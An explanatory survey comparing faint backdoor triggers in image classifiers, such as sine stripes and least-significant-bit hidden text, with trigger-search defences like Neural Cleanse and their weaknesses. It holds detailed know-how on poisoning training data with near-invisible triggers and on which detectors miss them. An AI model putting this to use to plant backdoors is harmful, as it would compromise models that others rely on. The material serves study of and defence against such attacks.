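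Several papers use Δ = 20 on CIFAR-10 and say they follow the original settings, but the original paper never used CIFAR-10. It used Δ = 20 on traffic signs, where *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* had to triple the strength. The 2019 conditions were easier, with 16 classes and averages over the best seven, which probably explains part of the difference.

SIG's success rate depends heavily on its settings. With half of a CIFAR-10 class altered, it succeeds 69% of the time in Huynh's test at Δ = 25 and 98% of the time in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* at Δ = 40. A defence that fails against the Δ = 40 version, whose stripes have a PSNR of 19 dB, may have a real weakness, but the failure is poor evidence that small triggers caused it. This is true even when a paper lists SIG among the stealthy attacks, as the long-tailed study does.

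### From classes to head angles

Many vision models output numbers instead of a class. In *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gulyás (2025) applied SIG to networks that estimate the three angles of a person's head. The target was therefore a range, with all three angles within 10° of facing forward. One practical case is exam-monitoring software that treats a forward-facing head as normal behaviour.

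In the clean-label version, Gulyás added a ramp to training images of people who were facing forward. The success rate in the thesis counts every triggered image whose estimate lands in the target range, including images of people who were already facing forward. A stricter measure counts only images of people facing elsewhere whose estimate moves into the range when the trigger is added. When every training image in the target range had a ramp of Δ = 20 and the test ramp was equally strong, the success rate was 46% and the stricter measure was 21%. With a test ramp of 70 levels, they rose to 87% and 76%.

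Training with a ramp of 70 levels gave worse results at every test strength. When the test ramp was also 70, the results were only 54% and 32%. This resembles Flynn's finding that a training trigger that is too strong can weaken a backdoor.

In the thesis, Gulyás also tested the same trigger on the same data with changed labels. The 54% came from altering every forward-facing image, about 27% of the data, without changing their labels. When Gulyás instead altered 10% of the training images, whatever their pose, and set their angles to zero, the same 70-level ramp reached 100%, and 91% on the stricter measure.

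A third version, between these two, added the trigger to half of the images within 15° of facing forward and set their angles to exactly zero, so the labels were false but by less than 15°. The trigger was a wave whose formula multiplies the row number by the column number, which gives a more intricate pattern than SIG's straight stripes. At a strength of 5 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 38 dB, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, or 64% on the stricter measure. At 20 levels, success on the stricter measure rose to 88–92%. The slightly false labels thus made up for much of the extra signal strength that SIG needed.

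The damage to ordinary accuracy is harder to judge. The average error was 2.7° for the clean model and about 6° for the backdoored ones, but Gulyás tested the clean model on a random fifth of the images and the backdoored models on whole folders held out from training. The data set has only 20 participants, so a random split probably puts very similar images of the same person in both the training and test sets, which would make the clean model look more accurate than it is.

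## Triggers written into the least significant bits of pixels (2019–2020)

SIG's stripes usually change pixel values by 20 levels or more, but steganography has long used changes of a single level to hide messages. Its most common method for images is least-significant-bit (LSB) substitution, which overwrites the lowest bits of the pixel values. In 2019, Li and colleagues used this method to create a backdoor trigger by hiding a line of text in each poisoned image.

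### Hiding a text in pixel values

A computer stores a pixel value from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, or bits. The leftmost bit counts for 128 levels and the rightmost, the least significant bit, for one. The value 138 is 10001010 in binary, because 128 + 8 + 2 = 138. To hide a 1 there, LSB substitution overwrites the last bit, which gives 10001011, or 139. To hide a 0, it leaves the value at 138. (The paper uses the same example but misprints 138 as 10000110, which is 134.)

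Li's trigger is a word repeated many times. Most tests used "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at eight bits per character. The attacker writes these bits in order into the least significant bits of the image's pixel values. If there are more bits than values, the attacker returns to the start of the image and continues in the second-lowest bits.

A bit plane consists of the bits at one position, such as the last, in every value of an image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so each plane holds 3,072 bits. The 500-character text takes 4,000 bits, which fill the lowest plane and spill 928 bits into the second. Overwriting the lowest bit changes a value by at most one level, and overwriting the lowest two changes it by at most three.

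The average change follows if the old and new bits behave like coin flips. Half of the values with one overwritten bit then keep their old value and half change by one level, so their mean squared change is 0.5. For values with two overwritten bits, it is 2.5. This gives the following sizes on a 32×32 colour image:

| Characters | Bits | Largest change (levels) | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
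| 200 | 1,600 | 1 | 0.26 | 54.0 |
| 384 (one full plane) | 3,072 | 1 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 3 | 1.10 | 47.7 |
| 600 | 4,800 | 3 | 1.63 | 46.0 |
| 1,536 (four full planes) | 12,288 | 15 | 42.5 | 31.8 |

Li's team set the limit in the last row on the grounds that larger changes become obvious. The 500-character trigger is tiny by ℓ2, ℓ∞ and PSNR, although it changes more than half of the values in the image. Its ℓ2 length is about 58 levels, compared with 784 for a sine of Δ = 20.

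### How visible it is

Li and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS and with PASS, a score that aligns two images and then computes their SSIM. As with SSIM, identical images score 1. The paper compares the 500-character text with two triggers from BadNets, a single bright pixel and a pattern of four:

| Images | PASS: text / one pixel / four pixels | LPIPS: text / one pixel / four pixels |
|---|---|---|
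| MNIST | 0.9994 / 0.9890 / 0.9610 | 0.00003 / 0.0068 / 0.0247 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9997 / 0.9916 / 0.9714 | 0.00014 / 0.0079 / 0.0238 |
| GTSRB | 0.9997 / 0.9909 / 0.9695 | 0.00012 / 0.0063 / 0.0214 |

In *Poison Ink*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could spot an LSB trigger. Their version had a PSNR of 51.1 dB, which matches one fully overwritten bit plane. Thirty volunteers who knew about backdoor attacks tried to pick the clean image from side-by-side clean and poisoned copies. They chose wrongly 51.7% of the time on ImageNet photographs and 43.3% on CIFAR-10; guessing would give 50% on either. They made no mistakes with the patch, blended-picture or sine triggers.

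It is unclear whether the 43.3% error rate means that people can sometimes see the trigger in small images. With the 1,500 answers per attack that the paper reports, the difference from 50% would be too large to attribute to chance. But every error rate in the paper is a whole number of sixtieths (31/60 and 26/60 for the LSB trigger), so each may rest on only about 60 answers, and both results would then be compatible with guessing. Either way, the volunteers had the original image for comparison, which an inspector would normally lack.

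### What the attack achieved

Li's team started with a trained classifier. They hid the text in a share of the images from one source class, relabeled those images as the target class, and retrained the classifier on them together with the original training set. The success rates below are measured only on triggered images from the source class, and the poisoning rates are shares of that class.

A longer text made the backdoor much quicker to learn. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, retraining took 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with a 200-character text but only 11 with a 600-character text. By the estimates above, the mean squared change to the image is about six times as large with the longer text, and the PASS score fell as the text grew.

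For the 500-character text, the main results were:

- On MNIST, with 10% of the 4s poisoned and the 7 as the target, the attack succeeded 98.17% of the time after 20 epochs. Across all 90 pairs of digits, the worst result was 68.22%, for turning a 2 into a 6.
- On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class gave 96.6% success. That is 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set.
- On GTSRB, the attack needed 22% of the source class to reach 95.11%.

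Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed close to that of the original classifier. The largest drop on MNIST was from 99.5% to 96.19%.

The MNIST comparison with BadNets shows the advantage of spreading a trigger out. The text was easier to learn than the single bright pixel, though far fainter by both visibility scores. The bright pixel needed half of the source class to be poisoned and 80 epochs of training to reach 99.49%. The four-pixel pattern was faster to learn than the text, reaching 99.19% in five epochs at the same poisoning rate.

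It is unclear how the MNIST tests fit 4,000 bits into each image. A 28×28 greyscale image has only 784 values, so the bits would fill five planes and part of a sixth, exceeding the paper's limit of four. Some values could then change by up to 63 levels. The near-perfect PASS and LPIPS scores suggest a much smaller change, so the team may have shortened the text or converted the images to a larger format.

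For traffic signs, Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they changed the labels but hid no text:

| Source sign → target sign | Success with hidden text | Success with changed labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.59% | 0.00% |
| Warning → stop | 98.89% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.41% | 0.00% |

This rules out the false labels alone having taught the network to confuse the two signs, so the network must have learned to respond to the text.

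Although the trigger is faint, the false labels are as easy to spot as those in BadNets. Most of the tests are also less demanding than usual for a backdoor, because the trigger only has to work on one class. The attacker also controls the retraining, including its length, and on MNIST used small batches and a low learning rate. These conditions fit a dishonest training service better than a data supplier.

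### Why half a level can be enough

Unlike a sine wave, the LSB trigger changes each image differently. Where the text has a 1, a value whose last bit is 0 rises by one level and a value whose last bit is 1 stays the same, so the average change is +½ level. Where the text has a 0, the average change is −½ level. Across images, the text therefore moves each value by half a level on average, always in the same direction at the same position, and the rest of the change varies like noise.

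A weighted sum over the whole image can detect this average shift, as it can a pattern of ±5 levels. For one full plane on a 32×32 colour image, the shift along the trigger's direction is ½·√3,072, or about 28 levels, compared with 277 for the ±5 pattern. The 500-character text spills into the second plane, which raises the shift to about 41 levels and helps to explain why networks learned longer texts faster. A network could instead learn to read the last bit, but that would require a function whose output flips with every one-level change in brightness, so the average shift is probably the easier cue.

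The task is simpler on MNIST because most background pixels are 0, so writing a 1 into the least significant bit always raises them by exactly one level. The constant background also helped Liao's one-level mask.

At the same PSNR, one full plane on a 224×224 colour image gives a shift of ½·√150,528, or about 194 levels, seven times as much as on a 32×32 image. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the training images with the LSB trigger. The attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet but only 14.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 classifier treated the trigger as random noise. The classifier was also only 87.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 91.4% for a clean model and at least 91.2% for the other six attacks. This drop would be expected if the network failed to learn the trigger and the false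 labels only made it less accurate.

Several differences between the two tests may explain why Zhang's trigger failed while Li's reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhang's trigger had to work on images from every class, and its PSNR implies that it changed only the lowest bit plane. Li's text also changed the second plane, and Li's team retrained a classifier that was already trained. Zhang's team also trained with transformations such as rotation and cropping followed by resizing, which blend neighbouring values and so scramble the low bits. Neither paper tests these differences separately. But Li's 200-character trigger, which also stayed in the lowest plane, took 300 epochs to learn, so a trigger that changes pixel values by at most one level seems close to the limit of what a classifier can learn on photographs this small.

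The trigger also depends on the low bits reaching the classifier intact, and lossy compression may alter them. Rotating Zhang's triggered ImageNet photographs by 15 degrees cut the attack's success rate from 97.3% to 0.9%.

A later variant gained reliability by making larger changes to the image. *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* (2025) overwrites the lowest four bits in a square that covers a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image. The new bits encode the texture of a trigger picture, and the square's position varies from image to image. With 10% of the training images poisoned and their labels changed, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. The success rate rose as the number of overwritten bits increased from one to four. The PSNR was 36.2 dB, so the mean squared change was about fourteen times that of Li's 500-character text.

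### Noise held small by a penalty

Li and colleagues also built a trigger that contains no message. The attacker takes a trained network and picks a neuron in the layer before the output that contributes strongly to the target class's score. An optimiser then adjusts random noise to increase that neuron's activity, while a penalty on the noise's ℓ2, ℓ0 or ℓ∞ size keeps it small. The attacker adds this noise to training images from any class, changes their labels to the target class and retrains the network.

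Like Liao's adaptive mask, this noise pushes images in a direction the network already responds to, so retraining sometimes takes only two or three epochs. With the ℓ2 penalty, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every size tested. On GTSRB, its success rate exceeded 80% only when the noise's ℓ2 norm was above 9.

The size of these triggers is hard to determine because the scale of their ℓ2 lengths is unclear. The lengths can't be in pixel levels, since the paper also uses a maximum change of 0.1, and an image file cannot store a tenth of a level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 length of 5 equals 1,275 levels, about the same as the blended picture measured earlier. But a trigger of length 10 has a PASS score of 0.998 on CIFAR-10, which seems too good for such a large change, so the scale may be different. The same trigger has an LPIPS score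 of 0.0156, about twice that of a single bright pixel and more than 100 times that of the hidden text.

### Steganalysis

Steganalysis is the study of how to detect hidden messages. LSB substitution is easy to detect because it only swaps values within fixed pairs, such as 138 and 139, so 138 never becomes 137.

The chi-square attack, published in 2000, uses these pairs to detect hidden messages. Suppose 300 pixels in a clean image have the value 138 and 200 have the value 139. Writing a random message into the lowest bit of every pixel moves about half of each group to the other value, which leaves about 250 of each. If the counts are nearly equal across many pairs, the image probably contains a message.

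*Steganalysis (2014)* describes RS analysis, which compares neighbouring pixels instead. The method divides the image into groups of four pixels and measures each group's roughness by adding up the differences between neighbours. It then swaps some values within the pairs (138 with 139) and, separately, across them (137 with 138). In a clean photograph, both kinds of swap make about the same number of groups rougher. Hiding a message upsets this balance because it already swaps many values within the pairs.

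Boehm (2014), in *StegExpose*, combined four such tests and ran them on 10,000 clean photographs and 5,200 in which four common programs had hidden messages. At its default setting, the combined test caught 90% of the altered photographs and flagged 11% of the clean ones. The hidden data averaged 14% of the image's size, similar to the 16% that Li's text takes up in a CIFAR-10 image. But Boehm's photographs had about 200 times as many pixels, which gave the tests more data to work with.

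The square root law describes this effect. In the form given by *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), an image with four times as many pixels can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. In *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework*, Joshi and Bhand (2026) ran RS analysis on 256×256 images and detected 92% of messages at their heaviest setting, 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 26,000 bits per image. By the square root law, a 32×32 image would carry the same risk at about 3,300 bits, and Li's text has 4,000. The comparison is rough because Joshi and Bhand used computer-generated images, and a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Still, it suggests that a text this long would be at considerable risk of detection even in a very small image.

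Li's text also leaves more obvious traces than a normal secret message, which the sender would usually encrypt or compress first. Only 16 of the 40 bits in the codes for "Apple" are ones, so about 40% of the image's values are odd after the attack, compared with roughly half in a typical photograph. With 3,072 values, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance.

The poisoned images also have identical lowest bit planes, since the attacker writes the same text from the same starting point each time. Li and colleagues argue that a person would struggle to notice the altered images in a large training set, but a short program could find them by comparing last bits, because unrelated photographs agree in only about half of theirs. This comparison requires the training images in their original form, which the buyer of a finished model does not have.

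Li and colleagues got the idea for the attack from the fact that software can detect LSB messages. If a neural network can learn to tell images with hidden messages from clean ones, then retraining can teach a classifier to do the same. The classifier's task is easier, because it only has to recognise one text, while a steganalyst has to detect messages of any content. The trigger works because a network can detect the hidden text, which means that detection software can find it too.

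Neural detectors have since become very accurate on hiding methods they know. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve methods that use neural networks to hide pictures or text, but did not test plain LSB substitution. It scored the detectors by F1, which combines missed messages and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On one of the two image sets, the two best detectors averaged between 0.968 and 0.997. The same two scored 0.997 and 0.999 against DeepMIH, which hides a whole picture with a PSNR of 44 dB. Three weaker detectors scored below 0.6, so the choice of detector mattered more than how faint the change was.

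The detectors were also fast, with the two best taking about half an hour to train and 1.5 milliseconds to check an image. But they became much less accurate when the images came from a different source or contained messages hidden by a method they had not been trained on. A defender who suspects LSB substitution can produce examples and train a detector on them, but that detector may miss a trigger hidden another way.

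## Searching a trained model for its trigger (2019 onwards)

The buyer of a finished model has no training images to inspect but can still search the model for a trigger, a method called trigger inversion. If a backdoor lets one small change move images from every other class into the target class, then reaching that class takes a smaller change than reaching the others, and a search can measure the difference.

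### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known search of this kind in 2019. The defender needs the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images. For one class t, the search looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that together change an image x:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern's colour replaces the image's own. Gradient descent adjusts both to minimise this sum over the clean images:

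loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·Σ|mᵢ|

The first term is small when the model f assigns the changed images to t. The second term adds up the mask's values (its ℓ1 norm), so it is small when the change covers little of the image. The program adjusts λ during the search so that f still assigns more than 99% of the changed images to t.

The defender repeats the search for every class and then looks for a class with an abnormally small mask. Neural Cleanse computes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826·MAD. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the median mask covers 80 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class with a 30-pixel mask has an index of 50/14.8, or about 3.4. Neural Cleanse flags a class if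 its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Wang's team tested six backdoored models that classify digits, traffic signs or faces. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were backdoored with an earlier attack that tunes the trigger to particular neurons, and their triggers covered 7%. The highest index was above 3 in all six models and below 2 in their clean counterparts.

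The recovered trigger appeared in the right place for the white squares. In the other two models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was a sixth to an eleventh as large as the attacker's trigger. Every recovered trigger still worked more than 97.5% of the time.

The threshold of 2 produces many false alarms when there are many classes. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes fall that far below the median by chance. In a face model with 1,283 people, that would be about 29 false alarms, and Neural Cleanse raised 23. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a version that drops unpromising classes early.

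Wang and colleagues also reported where the method breaks down:

- On 32×32 traffic signs, a square larger than 14×14 pixels needed a mask about as big as those of clean classes.
- When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual, and the outlier test became unreliable.
- A backdoor that works on only one source class is hard to find with a search that uses images from all classes. The team therefore ran a separate search for each pair of source and target class, which found such a backdoor on MNIST.

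The triggers in these tests were visible patches, so none of the three weaknesses depends on a faint trigger.

### What the mask penalty does to a faint pattern

The penalty on the mask measures a trigger's size by the sum of the mask values rather than by ℓ2 length. In a 32×32 image with every value near 128, a fully opaque mask pixel can raise or lower each value by about 127 levels. The ±5 pattern from the first worked example therefore needs a mask value of 5/127, or about 0.04, at each of the 1,024 pixels. The total is about 40, the same as for a patch of 40 solid pixels. For a solid 3×3 patch, the total is only 9, although the patch's ℓ2 length is about 2.4 times that of the ±5 pattern.

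Suppose the model detects the faint pattern with an evenly weighted sum over the image. Completely overwriting 40 pixels, each in the direction of the pattern, moves that sum as far as changing every value by 5. Both solutions have a mask total of 40, so the penalty is the same. But a real network responds more strongly to some pixels than to others, so the solution with the lowest penalty overwrites those pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. The search therefore tends to return a few solid specks even if the attacker's trigger covered the whole image. A penalty on the squares of the mask values would strongly favour the spread-out version, which would have a penalty of 1.6, compared with 40 for the overwritten pixels.

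This is why Neural Cleanse recovers image-wide patterns badly. Li and colleagues found that its recovered triggers looked very different from the hidden text and most of the noise patterns they had used as triggers.

Neural Cleanse only has to find an abnormally small mask to detect a backdoor, even if the result is a poor copy of the trigger. A mask total of 40 is far below the 196 pixels of a 14×14 square trigger, which Neural Cleanse could still detect on traffic signs. By the same arithmetic, the total for SIG's sine is about 100 at Δ = 20 and about 300 at Δ = 60. These totals are upper limits, because the model may also respond to part of a trigger or to a weaker copy. Still, they suggest that the stronger, more visible sine is harder for Neural Cleanse to flag than the weaker one.

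### Li's triggers against Neural Cleanse

Li's team rebuilt Neural Cleanse and ran it on backdoored traffic-sign models in three settings. In the first, the trigger made the model classify images of any class as class 28. In the second, the trigger worked only on images of class 4, which the model then classified as class 7. In the third, each of the 43 classes had its own trigger.

| Trigger | Any source class, target 28: classes flagged | One source class, target 7: classes flagged | Trigger for every class: highest index |
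|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 square | 2, 12, 28 | not tested | not tested |
| Hidden text | not reported | 0, 1, 2 | 1.37 |
| Noise, ℓ2 penalty | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.80 |
| Noise, ℓ0 penalty | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| Noise, ℓ∞ penalty | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.57 |

When any image could carry the trigger, Neural Cleanse flagged the attacker's target class every time. It did better on the ℓ2 noise than on the visible square, for which it also raised two false alarms. Li and colleagues report no detection result for the hidden text in this setting, so the direct evidence covers only the noise triggers.

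When the backdoors had one source class, Neural Cleanse never flagged class 7, although the backdoors worked 94–97% of the time. It did flag other classes, so a cautious buyer might have rejected these models anyway. Those flags may have been due to chance, because a threshold of 2 would produce about one false alarm among 43 classes, and Li's team reports no run on a clean model for comparison.

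When every class had a trigger, no index reached 2. The accuracy and success figures for two of these models (the ones with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ noise) exactly match those from the first setting, which may be a copying error. The figures for the hidden text don't match any others, and its 43 backdoors worked 91% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues conclude that their invisible triggers can evade Neural Cleanse, but their results are better explained by which classes the attacks covered. Detection failed when the trigger worked on only one source class or when the attack targeted every class, and Wang's team, which developed Neural Cleanse, had already described both weaknesses using visible patches. Li's team also attributes the one-source failure to Neural Cleanse's assumption that a backdoor works on images from every class other than the target. They did not try the search over each pair of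 source and target classes that Wang's team had proposed for that case.

A defender may be able to repair a model even if it has backdoors targeting every class. When Wang's team planted a visible trigger for every traffic-sign class, the outlier test was useless, but the search still recovered a trigger for each one. Retraining the model to ignore these triggers cut the attack's average success rate to 2.83%.

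### The smallest change for every pair of classes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, designed a search specifically for faint triggers. It has no mask. For a source class s and a target class t, it looks for the smallest pattern v that sends most images of s to t when added to them:

minimise ‖v‖ such that at least 80% of the images x + v from class s receive the label t

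The program starts with v = 0 and changes v step by step to raise the model's average probability for t. It stops as soon as the model classifies 80% of the images as t, which limits unnecessary growth in v. The result approximates the true minimum.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and therefore 90 ordered pairs. The method takes the reciprocal r = 1/‖v‖ for each, so that an unusually small pattern gives an unusually large number. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine pairs. The method therefore sets the nine largest reciprocals aside and fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, to the remaining 81. The fit takes into account that these are the smallest 81 of the 90. The last step is to calculate how likely it is that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least as large as the one observed:

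p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

Here G(r) is the fitted probability that an ordinary pair's value is at most r. If p is below 0.05, the method reports a backdoor and identifies the pair. The exponent allows for 90 chances of a false alarm, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the same threshold however many classes there are. When Xiang's team fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting nine aside, the method found only 44–52% of the backdoors.

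The team trained 100 CIFAR-10 models, 25 of them clean and 75 with a backdoor that made them classify images as "truck". They used two triggers. One changed a single colour value in each of four pixels by about 76 levels. The other was a chessboard pattern that raised every second pixel by 1.3 levels, for a PSNR of about 49 dB. An image file would round 1.3 levels to 1, but the team worked with unrounded values. Some backdoors worked only on images of automobiles, and others on images from all nine classes other than truck. The backdoors succeeded 97–99% of the time on average.

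The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected and the percentage of clean models that it correctly passed:

| Method | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair search, ℓ2 length | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Pair search, ℓ1 length | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse, ℓ1 penalty | 36 | 16 | 100 | 84 |
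| Neural Cleanse, ℓ2 penalty | 56 | 64 | 100 | 72 |

The two chessboard columns separate the effect of the trigger's size from that of the attack's scope more cleanly than Li's tests could. The chessboard has the same strength in both columns, and the number of poisoned images is similar (1,000 and 900). Standard Neural Cleanse found all 25 backdoors when the trigger worked on nine classes, but only four of 25 when it worked on one. A change of 1.3 levels per pixel therefore did not prevent a method designed for patches from finding the backdoors, as long as the trigger worked on every class.

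The ℓ2 penalty helped Neural Cleanse most with the one-class chessboard, raising detection from 16% to 64%. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since an ℓ2 penalty no longer favours solid pixels. The ℓ2 penalty also produced more false alarms. Xiang's team chose its own settings for Neural Cleanse, including a target of 80% of images instead of 99%, so Wang's team might have got somewhat different numbers.

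The pair search took an average of 698 seconds per model, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues calculated that the two methods need the same total computation per step, because Neural Cleanse runs ten searches, each on images from nine classes, while the pair search runs 90, each on images from one class. This holds only if Neural Cleanse uses more images when there are more classes. Wang's team estimated that searching every pair multiplies the work by the number of classes. The face model, with 1,283 people, would have about 1.6 million pairs.

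The defender in these tests had 100 clean images per class. For the four-pixel trigger, ten per class were enough for a detection rate above 80%.

The method sometimes identifies the wrong source class. A trigger trained on automobiles often works on similar classes too, and one of those can need the smallest change. The pair search missed 8% of the one-class chessboard backdoors because it identified the wrong source class, but it always identified the right target class.

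The method has other, more serious weaknesses. Two naturally similar classes can look like a backdoored pair, and adding a visible object as a trigger may change the image more than moving it between two ordinary classes would. It also assumes a single target class, so a separate trigger for every class, as in Li's third setting, would probably defeat it.

Searching for an added pattern also fails when the attacker replaces pixels instead of adding to them. Xiang's team solved this by searching for a change to the output of the network's first layer rather than to the image. This method found the replacement patches and also detected 88% of the four-pixel backdoors and all the chessboard ones, with no false alarms.

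### Is a fainter trigger easier to find?

A faint trigger is a disadvantage to the attacker in a minimum-norm search, because the smallest pattern that works can't be larger than the attacker's own trigger. The fainter the trigger, the more the backdoored pair should stand out.

For ordinary pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the search needed patterns with an ℓ2 length of about 317 levels. The 1.3-level chessboard has a length of 51 levels, and the average shift from Li's 500-character text has a length of only about 41. If networks detect the text through this shift, a minimum-norm search should find a very small pattern, but Li's team did not run one.

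SIG's sine at Δ = 20 has a length of 784 levels, more than twice the change needed to move images between an ordinary pair of classes. That length is an upper limit on the change the backdoor needs, and it is too high to guarantee detection, so detection depends on whether a much weaker sine also triggers the backdoor.

One of Xiang's experiments suggests that weaker copies of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. The team trained 25 more models with the chessboard at six times the strength, giving it a length of 306 levels, about the same as the patterns for ordinary pairs. A stronger trigger should in principle be harder to find, but the method still detected the backdoor in all 25 models. The patterns it found were chessboards with a length of only about 26 levels, less than a tenth of the attacker's.

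### Why a rough guess is enough

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why gradient descent can find triggers. It finds a trigger only if it starts close enough and doesn't step over it, so a backdoor that responded to one exact pattern would be almost impossible to find. But existing attacks plant backdoors that respond to many variants of their trigger. Zhu's team found that a trigger can often be disturbed more before the backdoor fails than the features used for the model's ordinary task can be before that task fails. They suggest this is because most triggers are simple patterns.

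They measured the tolerance as the smallest disturbance to the trigger that makes the model stop giving the target label, averaged over many images. They compared this "effective radius" with how well Neural Cleanse distinguished backdoored CIFAR-10 models from clean ones, using ten attacks and ten backdoored models for each. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in detection performance (r² = 0.60).

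That figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten attacks, which also differ in other ways. But the radius is a more direct explanation than the perturbation budget, because it describes the model's response rather than the image's appearance. A faint trigger can have a wide or narrow radius. Zhu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can shrink the radius without weakening the backdoor, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

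### Searching for other kinds of trigger

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier searches assumed a fixed pattern of pixels and so missed triggers such as a change of image style. ISSBA, whose pattern differs from image to image, also resisted Neural Cleanse.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches within several families of trigger in turn, including patches, blended patterns and warps, using only the model's output probabilities. The search uses simulated annealing, which starts from a random trigger, repeatedly makes a small random change and keeps it if the trigger works better. Early on, it sometimes also keeps changes that make the trigger worse, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

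A plain success rate would be a poor guide for such a search, since a slightly better trigger may not yet change any label. For each image, the method therefore takes the margin δ, the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and averages a smooth function of it:

smooth success rate = average of 1/(1 + e^(−λδ))

With a suitable λ, this is almost equal to the ordinary success rate but responds to small improvements. The method reports a backdoor if the best trigger it finds scores above a fixed threshold, normally 95%. It does not compare classes, so an attacker gains nothing by giving each class its own trigger.

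The team tested the method on 2,000 models from a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For triggers blended into the whole image, the AUROC was 1.0 on all four data sets. For patches, it was 1.0 on three and 0.9 on MNIST, where some patches were large enough to overwrite the digit. The image-wide triggers were therefore at least as easy to detect as the patches.

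LIRA, a 2021 attack, is a harder test of whether a search can find faint triggers. It trains a neural network to add a different faint noise pattern to each image. Popovic and colleagues searched for a single fixed noise pattern with a tight limit on its size, and detected the backdoored models with an AUROC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. The models had evidently learned to respond to fixed patterns too, although they were trained with a different pattern for each image.

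The margin was narrower than the perfect scores suggest. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patterns averaged a smooth success rate of 75% in models with a LIRA backdoor and 16% in clean models. The two groups are easy to separate, but the usual threshold of 95% would miss a typical LIRA model, so a defender would have to choose a lower one without knowing which attack to expect.

For WaNet, the method searched through possible warps instead of noise patterns. It again perfectly separated backdoored models, which averaged 98% or more, from clean ones, which averaged below 50%.

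The eight attacks in the study did not include SIG, the hidden text or ISSBA. The search for blended triggers covers SIG in principle, because SIG's sine is a fixed pattern over the whole image. The search suits the hidden text less well, because the change to each pixel depends on that pixel's original value.

### Removing one trigger can leave others

Once a search has found a working trigger, the defender can use it to repair the model. Wang's team usually took a tenth of the training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the model on this set for one more pass. In all six models, the repair cut the success rate of the attacker's original trigger from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

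The repair also worked on the two models in which the recovered trigger had the wrong position and size. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that the repair cannot work against their triggers because Neural Cleanse does not recover them accurately. They did not test the repair on their own models.

Wang's team also switched off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In one of those two models, this cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who checked only the recovered trigger would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

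Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied cases in which a defence stops the attacker's trigger but other triggers still work. They computed the average difference between the network's internal features for triggered and clean images, which gave them a direction in which the trigger moves an image's features. They then altered each test image to raise the target class's score and move the image's features in that direction.

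They applied two published repairs, BAN and NAD, to CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors, the last of which generates a new trigger for each image. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean model's internal responses.

| Repair | Success of original triggers | Success of alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
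| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

Retraining the models on correctly labelled images containing the alternative triggers did not help much either. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, a search after retraining found further changes of at most 8 levels that worked more than 95% of the time.

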